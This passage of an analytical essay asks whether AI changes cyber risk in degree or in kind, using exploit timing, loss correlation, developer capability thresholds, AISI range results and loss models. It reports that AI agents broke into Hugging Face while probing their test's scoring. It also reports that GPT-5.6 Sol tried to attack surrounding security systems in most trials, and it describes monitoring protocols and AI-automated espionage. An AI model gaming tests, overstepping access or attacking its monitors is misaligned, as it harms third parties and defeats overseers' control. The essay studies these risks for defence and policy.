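Some processes change character when one quantity overtakes another. A worm grows instead of dying out when its reproduction number passes 1, for example. The race between exploits and repairs has a tipping point too. If owners repair a flaw r days after the maker releases a fix, and attackers have an exploit e days after the release, the owners are exposed for

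max(0, r − e) days.

Suppose repair takes 30 days:

| Time to exploit | Days of exposure |
|---|---|
| 60 days | 0 |
| 40 days | 0 |
| 20 days | 10 |
| 10 days | 20 |
| 7 days before the fix | 37 |

If defenders take 30 days to patch a flaw, cutting the time to exploit it from 60 days to 40 makes no difference because the patch still comes first, but cutting it to 20 creates ten days of exposure. Faster exploits after that only lengthen the exposure.

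Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average time to exploit of 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. If repairs take 30 days, exploits were already arriving before repairs, on average, by the end of 2024. Kutscher does not consider even 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. So a claim that AI is about to put exploits ahead of repairs is largely a false positive, at least for the flaws in these averages.

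Averages can also mislead. Suppose owners take 30 days to install a fix, and attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its fix is released and another 46 days after. Owners are exposed to the first flaw for 90 days and never to the second, but a calculation using the average exploit time of −7 days would give 37 days of exposure. Averaging repair times can hide exposure too. If half of all owners take 10 days and the other half take 50, the average is 30, but an exploit that arrives after 40 days still threatens the slower half. Good evidence would therefore give the full range of exploit times and repair times for the same set of flaws.

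Another of Mandiant's figures shows attackers crossing a tipping point through better organisation. Some criminals specialise in breaking in, then hand the access to another group, which might install ransomware. The median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools in advance. A security team that needs an hour to deal with a routine alert would typically have finished more than seven hours before the hand-off in 2022, but almost an hour after it in 2025. Cutting the time from 22 seconds to one second would be another large percentage reduction, but it would make no difference to that team.

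### Have separate losses become linked?

Losses don't have to be completely linked for this to matter. If n firms each have a loss with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

σ√(n[1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

For the 1,000 firms, σ is about $1 million:

| Correlation between any two firms | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | $31 million |
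| 0.01 | $104 million |
| 0.1 | $316 million |
| 1 | $995 million |

A correlation of 0.01 would be nearly impossible to notice by comparing two firms, but it more than triples the spread of the total.

Many firms already have the same security flaws because they use the same software. AI could spread the losses from those flaws across more firms by making attacks faster and more numerous. If a human team needs three days to attack each firm, and every firm installs the fix after 30 days, the team can attack only ten of the 1,000 firms. Agents working on all the firms at once could attack all 1,000 in the first three days.

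Brown and Carr warn that faster exploitation of widely used technology could produce "correlated losses clustered tightly in time". They add that companies that manage computers for many small firms may make each firm safer while concentrating the risk. This is hard to reconcile with their view that the change is only an acceleration. If their warning is right, the acceleration will produce a different kind of risk for insurers, even though each attack looks familiar.

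To show that losses have become linked, an investigator would need to trace them to a common flaw, supplier or attacker. People often mistake losses for linked ones just because they happen at the same time. On 8 July 2015, computer failures hit United Airlines, the New York Stock Exchange and the Wall Street Journal's website. Some people suspected a coordinated attack, but United traced its failure to a router, and the exchange traced its failure to a software update.

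### Can victims still recover?

Suppose a firm loses $1 million each day its computers are down, and has $20 million in cash. If it can restore everything from backups in three days, an attack costs it $3 million. If the attacker has destroyed the backups and rebuilding takes 60 days, the firm runs out of money on day 20. Multiplying likelihood by harm accounts for the 20-fold increase in harm, but not for the fact that a bankrupt firm can't make up its losses in later years.

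Kutscher reports that ransomware groups moved towards "recovery denial" in 2025, which left victims to either pay or rebuild. The groups deleted backups from cloud storage and attacked the systems that control who can log in. They also encrypted the storage behind hypervisors, which are programs that run many virtual machines on one physical machine. Encrypting that storage can disable all of those virtual machines at once.

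Some intruders also make it hard to tell whether a recovered system is clean. Mandiant found spies who hid in network devices for nearly 400 days, using malicious software that often survived restarts and attempts to remove it. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so they can't tell when such an intruder arrived, which makes it hard to know which backups are safe.

A good test is to make an organisation restore its systems assuming that the intruder had an administrator's password. If organisations that used to pass now fail, the kind of risk has changed. A very high cost does not by itself show such a change. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover was extremely expensive, but its factories restarted within weeks.

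### Is the line arbitrary?

Anderson ended his essay with an exchange in which F. Scott Fitzgerald says the rich are different from us and Ernest Hemingway replies that yes, they have more money. A sceptic could similarly say that AI attackers just have more skill and more time, and that any line between "more" and "different" is only a choice of words.

Where to draw the line between a larger risk and a different kind of risk is partly a choice, and people can reasonably disagree about it, especially for scarcity and recovery. An expert who costs a tenth as much is less scarce but still scarce, and a firm that takes six months to recover has suffered something between a nuisance and ruin. Clear cases can still be told apart, just as chemists can distinguish ammonia from sugar by handedness even though handedness develops gradually between them.

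Asking separate questions also helps avoid arguments about words. Schneier and his co-authors write of a possible "singularity event" for attackers, whereas Brown and Carr deny that Mythos is a qualitative break. Yet they largely agree that defenders are losing the time they relied on, so much of the dispute is about whether that loss counts as a difference of kind. Asking how long exploits and repairs take would settle more than debating the label.

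### Jumps that come from the scoring

Some researchers object, on more technical grounds, that apparent jumps in ability come from how people score the tests. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. If such abilities were common, a dangerous hacking skill could appear without warning.

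In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and a correct answer needs L tokens in a row, it scores about pᴸ. A smooth rise in p can then look like a sudden jump. The same arithmetic applies to an attack with 32 steps, like the one in AISI's corporate test, if each step succeeds or fails independently:

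| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed jumps in ability on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring methods, one that required an exact match and another that gave no credit for a near miss. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, its scores improved smoothly with model size. They did not claim that real jumps are impossible.

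Later results are mixed. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey since updated, object that partial credit can reward answers that are far off. A model that adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a fair score must measure whether a model can tell right options from wrong ones. Its experiments still showed jumps under smoother scores of that type. By contrast, Sun and Wang studied thousands of public models and found only gradual change on all twelve of their benchmarks, according to Berti and colleagues.

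Zhao and colleagues (2026), also covered in the survey, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, varying the random starting point. Near the critical size, the models split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, but someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump.

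For hacking, the scoring objection is a good reason to report completed steps as well as completed attacks, and to run more trials, because a model that fails all ten trials could still have a success rate of up to about 26%. But the objection concerns whether a change is sudden, and none of the five questions requires it to be. The time to exploit could fall predictably from 60 days to 20, at one day a month, and owners would still go from no exposure to ten days of it. All-or-nothing scores can also be appropriate, since a ransomware gang that never encrypts anything may earn nothing.

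### When more of the same is worse

An increase in quantity can do more harm than a change of kind. If the yearly chance of a loss rose from 1% to 5% for each of the 1,000 firms, and the losses stayed independent, the expected total would rise from $100 million to $500 million. Linking the losses while the chance stayed at 1% would be a change of kind, but the expected total would remain $100 million. A new route into a device that only ten people own would also be a change of kind, but it would hardly matter.

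So "qualitative" should not be used to mean "worse", and a government deciding where to spend money needs to know the size of a risk as well as its kind. The kind matters because it affects which defences will work. If attacks become more frequent but are otherwise the same, more of the existing defences will usually help. After a change of kind, they may help very little:

| What has changed | More of the same | A different defence |
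|---|---|---|
| A new route exists | Longer keys for a broken scheme | A scheme based on different mathematics |
| Expertise is no longer scarce | More experts at the largest firms | Products that are secure by default, for firms with no experts |
| Exploits arrive before repairs | Faster patching | Barriers and monitoring that work without a fix |
| Losses are linked | A slightly larger reserve at each firm | Varied suppliers, and cover for one enormous loss |
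| Victims can't recover | More backups on the same network | Backups that an intruder can't alter, with separate logins |

Patching shows the difference most clearly. If attackers start 20 days after a fix is released, a firm can eliminate its exposure by cutting its repair time from 30 days to 15. But if they start seven days before the release, even a firm that installs the fix instantly is exposed for a week, so spending more on patching can shorten the exposure but not to less than a week.

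Mistaking a familiar risk for a new kind of risk is also harmful. Kutscher says that the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from basic human and systemic failures. A company whose help desk will reset a password for any confident caller needs to verify who is calling, and it can do that without a new theory of AI risk.

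## Measuring a change of kind: thresholds, trends and loss models

AI developers have to judge a new model before anyone has used it to cause harm, so they can't wait for data on real attacks. Many rely on capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds that roughly separate a larger risk from a different kind of risk. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model is "Critical" if there is a real risk that it opens a "qualitatively new" route to such harm, with "no ready precedent".

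For cyber security, OpenAI turns these definitions into more concrete tests:

- **High:** the model removes a bottleneck that keeps attacks from growing in number. It might automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.
- **Critical:** the model develops working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems with no human help. Alternatively, it devises and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

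Under the framework, OpenAI must not release a High model without safeguards, and it must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that are strong enough. In August 2026 it announced that it would revise the framework, but the April 2025 wording was still current in late October, when Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) covered a second Critical model.

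OpenAI's concrete tests don't fit its general definitions very well. The kind of risk changes if expert labour stops limiting attacks, but OpenAI counts removing such a bottleneck as High rather than Critical. Governments have long employed people to write zero-day exploits for hardened systems, so a model could reach Critical by doing the same work without people. It is debatable whether that has "no ready precedent".

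### How OpenAI placed Astra at Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September and described some of the evidence.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra gained control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an exploit.

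The strongest evidence came from assessments led by experts. Astra built a complete attack on a hardened browser. Opening a single file let the attack escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to root access. Irregular's browser test had left out the sandbox, so OpenAI's result removes one of the main reasons for discounting Astra's exploits.

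Still, the published examples cover one browser and one operating system, while the threshold requires "many" critical systems. OpenAI also both gathered and judged this evidence. It had good reason to be cautious, because wrongly rating a model High rather than Critical could let a dangerous model out, while the opposite mistake causes a few weeks of delay.

The rating did have consequences. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models, prompted partly by Astra and partly by the Hugging Face attack. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It now monitors every use of Astra that involves tools, which takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. In July OpenAI took nine days to discover what its agents were doing. The monitoring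 system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the most serious alerts are false, and are expected to stop the work if they can't.

It is harder to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests disguised to get past its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra's training, though they would still face separate classifiers and account monitoring. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but sets no numerical threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objects that the framework commits OpenAI to little because it generally gives no level of assurance.

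Eight weeks after the Astra decision, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, also rated Critical, to its paying ChatGPT users and to developers. Terra costs $1 per million input tokens, and Help Net Security reports that OpenAI gives reading invoices as an example of its use. Terra has the protections built for Astra, so releasing it wasn't necessarily reckless. But the release shows that a Critical rating describes what a model could do without safeguards, and is a poor guide to how much danger the released product adds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

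Capability thresholds also leave out what a model is inclined to do. Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks, with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra never did, so Sol was the more dangerous model in this respect, even though its High rating put it below the threshold.

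### What other companies measure

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, collects the cyber thresholds of the main developers. The table gives four of them as they appeared in that paper.

| Developer | The model crosses the threshold if it can | What the threshold depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy version 2.2) | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | What the model can do |
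| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | How much harm results |
| Amazon | Let a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Who can attack |
| Microsoft | Give a low- to medium-skilled person meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | Who can attack |

OpenAI distinguishes new routes to harm from existing ones, but none of these four does. A model could cross Google DeepMind's threshold just by making familiar attacks more common. Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds come closest to detecting a change of kind, because they concern whether skill still limits who can attack.

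Jackson and colleagues argue that developers' thresholds often rest only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, and are only weakly connected to evidence about real attacks. They want thresholds to be quantitative, even if the numbers are uncertain, so that people can see when a model is approaching one. The criticism seems right about words like "many", "meaningful" and "significantly", because two careful teams could agree on every test result for a model and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

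People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI now wants developers to agree on shared levels of capability, measured partly by perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower figure. A perplexity threshold would avoid arguments about wording, and perplexity changes smoothly instead of jumping when a model completes its first attack. But nobody knows which perplexity corresponds to being able to take over a power company's network, so even a precise threshold would not measure that ability unless developers combined it with other tests.

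### When progress speeds up

A break in a trend is another possible sign of a change of kind. AISI tracks how long the cyber tasks that models can complete would take a human expert. Its estimate of the doubling time for this measure fell from 8 months to 4.7, and two newer models then did better than either trend predicted. AISI said in May 2026 that it was too early to tell whether a new trend had begun.

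Suppose models can complete one-hour tasks today. Reaching 40-hour tasks, an expert's working week, takes 5.3 doublings. That is about three and a half years if the doubling time is 8 months, and just over two years if it is 4.7 months. At the faster rate, models gain the same abilities in the same order, but sooner. Whether the kind of risk changes depends on what those abilities make possible, and models would gain them at the slower rate too.

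A trend in attackers' ability is of little use for judging risk without a comparable measure for defenders, because faster improvement matters more if defenders can't keep up. If attackers' and defenders' tools both improve twice as fast, their relative position may stay the same. But if owners still take 30 days to install a fix, attackers can get ahead.

Two models above a trend line are also hard to interpret, because a single jump and a faster rate look the same until there are later models to compare. A model that handles tasks twice as long as the trend predicts is one doubling, or 4.7 months, ahead. If later models stay 4.7 months ahead, there was a single jump and the old rate still holds, but if their lead keeps growing, the rate has increased.

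The testing method can produce a similar effect. When AISI raised the token budget, the best models it tested went from two-hour tasks to 14-hour tasks. At 4.7 months per doubling, that increase equals about 13 months of progress. A trend line that mixes small and large budgets could therefore bend sharply without any new model.

### The Zero Energy result

A sharper break came on 1 December 2026, with AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, harder than AISI's earlier ones, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted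 that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

AISI scores the range all or nothing, so the jump from 0% to 100% doesn't by itself show a sudden change in ability. More interestingly, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The agents had received only an objective, which is close to the second half of OpenAI's Critical definition. This is independent support for the Astra decision, though it came three months later.

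The cost of a run is evidence about whether expertise is still scarce. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, enough to hire an expert for 67 minutes at $150 an hour. The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no security team, human or AI, responded to what they did. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords in memory, because it didn't work well in the simulation. A badly configured router also let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he called it a significant step up, and his agency advises companies to treat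 risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI plans to fix the router and test models starting either outside or inside the network. Adding an active security team would reveal more. If the models still won nearly every time, companies would have to ask whether their existing defences work at all.

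### From test scores to expected losses

Even a perfect test score doesn't give the amount of harm to expect. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate it. They built models of nine types of attack, each of which multiplies four factors. This example, with invented figures, has the same structure:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
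|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage from each success | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected damage each year | $100 million | $360 million |

No factor rises by more than 60%, but the expected damage more than triples.

Murray and colleagues based the "without AI" column on reports of past attacks and had experts review the figures. They split the chance of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For the "with AI" column, they needed to know how a model's test scores would affect each factor. No direct data exist on this, so they asked nine cyber security experts. The experts looked at tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and estimated what attackers could achieve with an AI that could do those tasks. They gave estimates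 with ranges, discussed their disagreements, and then estimated again.

This took the nine experts a lot of time, so they covered only one type of attack, and language models stood in for experts on the rest. On the type both covered, the models' probabilities were close to the humans', but the models often predicted smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. They also gave more certain estimates, particularly about very capable AI, where the humans were least sure.

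A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates. It drew a random value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplied the four values, and repeated this many times to get a range for the total. In the example, suppose each "with AI" factor could plausibly be half or twice the figure shown. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the expected damage could plausibly be from $90 million to about $1.4 billion. The low end is slightly below the $100 million expected without AI.

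In the models, the best AI of the time raised the expected damage for seven of the nine types of attack. All four factors contributed, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published them mainly to help experts find out where they disagree. This is useful because two people who argue about how serious AI hacking is may differ only on the number of attackers.

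These loss models have a ceiling, because once an AI can do every task in the two benchmarks, a better AI gets the same score and therefore the same estimated damage. AI systems have been reaching top scores on public benchmarks quickly, so damage estimates based on such benchmarks may stop rising when they are most needed.

They also give an average yearly loss. The width of the range reflects the experts' uncertainty about that average. A year in which one flaw hits a thousand firms together would not be visible in the average itself. Such a loss model can show that a risk has grown, but it could easily fail to show that losses have become linked.

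### Can a model include a route nobody thought of?

Murray and colleagues represent each type of attack as a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of uncertain events with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. Jackson and colleagues recommend the same tool for setting thresholds.

Jackson and colleagues apply the idea to phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. A tiny network, again with invented numbers, might have three events. The attacker uses AI to personalise an email, the employee clicks on it, and the attacker gets into the account. Suppose 30% of attackers use AI, employees click on 20% of AI-written emails and 5% of others, and half of all clicks lead to a break-in. The chance that an email leads to a break-in is then

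0.5 × (0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 4.75%.

If new evidence shows that 60% of attackers use AI, the estimated chance of a break-in rises to 7%. A regulator who had set the limit at 6% could see in advance that the risk would cross it once about 47% of attackers used AI. The network can also be used to estimate causes from outcomes. Given that a break-in happened, the chance that the attacker used AI is 63%. The network can also be used to compare defences. A login device that made clicks ten times less likely to end in a break-in would reduce the risk more than stopping attackers from using AI.

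This is a clear improvement on a threshold defined by the word "significant". But the network covers only the events its builders included. If they include no event for an attacker who phones the help desk, the network assigns that route no probability. They could add an event called "something else", but they would have to guess its probability because the benchmark scores contain no information about it.

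A company can sometimes detect that the network is missing a route by comparing its prediction with what happens. In the example, the network predicts that only 10% of emails would lead to a break-in even if every attacker used AI. If the company found 15%, either some of the probabilities were wrong or attackers had a way in that the network lacked. This check works only after attackers have started using the new route, and only if somebody measures the result.

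The problem is worse for a change in who attacks. Murray and colleagues set out to model misuse, so their calculation starts with the number of people or groups who decide to launch an attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to learn about their test's scoring, and nobody had decided to attack the company. The calculation therefore cannot account for that break-in, however many criminal groups it assumes.

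Open-ended tests are a better way to find missing routes. The agents used a router fault that Zero Energy's builders did not know about. A test like this can reveal a new event to add to a loss model before a criminal causes it, although it can only find routes that exist in the simulated network.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used AI to spy on targets including government agencies and technology companies. The AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including finding flaws, moving through networks and copying data out. Jackson and colleagues call the development of such attacks a turning point and describe their speed and scale as "physically impossible for human teams".

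That phrase is too strong. A human team can't type as fast as an AI, but a government with enough teams could attack as many targets at once. The account also describes no new route to harm, because spies already find flaws and copy data. Stealing secrets is also no harder to undo when an AI does it.

The better argument for a change of kind is about labour. If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. This assumes the percentages measure working time, which they may not, since one human decision might take longer than hundreds of automated steps. The campaign is also weak evidence that AI lets unskilled people run such operations, because a state-sponsored group probably had skilled hackers already. The 2025 extortion campaign that Schneier and his co-authors described is more relevant. Jackson and colleagues report that the criminal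 had limited technical skill, yet attacked 17 organisations in a month and demanded up to $500,000.

On the evidence in these accounts, the espionage campaign showed a large increase in what a skilled group could do, and possibly the start of a change in who can do it. Records of staff hours would settle much of the disagreement. If GTG-1002 used as many people per victim as before, the AI's share of the work matters less than it appears to. If it used a tenth as many, expert labour was no longer much of a limit, at least for a group that already had some.

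### Mythos Preview

Brown and Carr, the insurance analysts who deny that Mythos Preview is a qualitative break, distinguish in Insurance Day between an attacker's ability, the attacker's desire to attack a particular target, and the attack's success in causing a loss. They think Mythos mostly affects ability. Attackers still have to get past divided networks, limited permissions and working alarms, and Brown and Carr cite a J.P. Morgan article which found that models do worse against active defenders and hardened systems.

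Results from later models have weakened part of this argument. Both Astra models broke into a hardened network, so hardening alone may not stop a model for long. Active defenders might still stop one, and the result is not direct evidence about Mythos Preview. The argument about intent is also weaker now, because the agents at Hugging Face caused a break-in that no criminal wanted.

The evidence for the opposite reading is Mythos Preview's large improvement at writing exploits for Firefox, a task at which its predecessor almost always failed. On this reading, many small firms were safe because the experts needed to attack them were scarce, and cheap exploits end that scarcity. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* sounds closer to Brown and Carr's view when it says that AI is changing the "speed, scale, and economics" of cyber security. But a change in economics can also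 be a change of kind if expertise stops being scarce.

The evidence so far favours Brown and Carr on new routes and leaves scarcity open. It doesn't show that Mythos Preview made victims unable to recover. For both cases, better data could answer most of the five questions:

| Question | Espionage campaign | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a new route? | Methods that investigators had never seen people use | An exploit for a system that well-funded attackers had failed to break |
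| Has a shortage ended? | Staff hours per victim, before and after AI | A lasting rise in skilled attacks on small firms |
| Has a tipping point passed? | Time from entry to theft, and victims' time to respond | Exploit times and repair times for the same flaws |
| Are losses linked? | Whether one flaw or supplier exposed several victims | Groups of insurance claims with a common cause |
| Can victims recover? | Whether they could be sure the spies had gone | Time to restore systems after attacks that used AI-written exploits |

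Insurers could check for linked losses with records they already keep. An insurer that receives 120 cyber claims a year averages ten a month. If the losses are independent, nearly every month should bring between 4 and 16 claims. If attacks became twice as common but stayed independent, the range would rise to about 11 to 29. Several months with two or three claims each, followed by one with 60, would suggest that the losses are linked, and investigators could then look for a shared flaw or supplier.

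Brown and Carr warn that insurance claims records describe past losses, and that waiting for them to confirm a change is "delay dressed as discipline". An insurer can already limit how much cover it sells to firms that depend on the same supplier, which would protect it from one enormous loss whichever reading of Mythos Preview turns out to be right.
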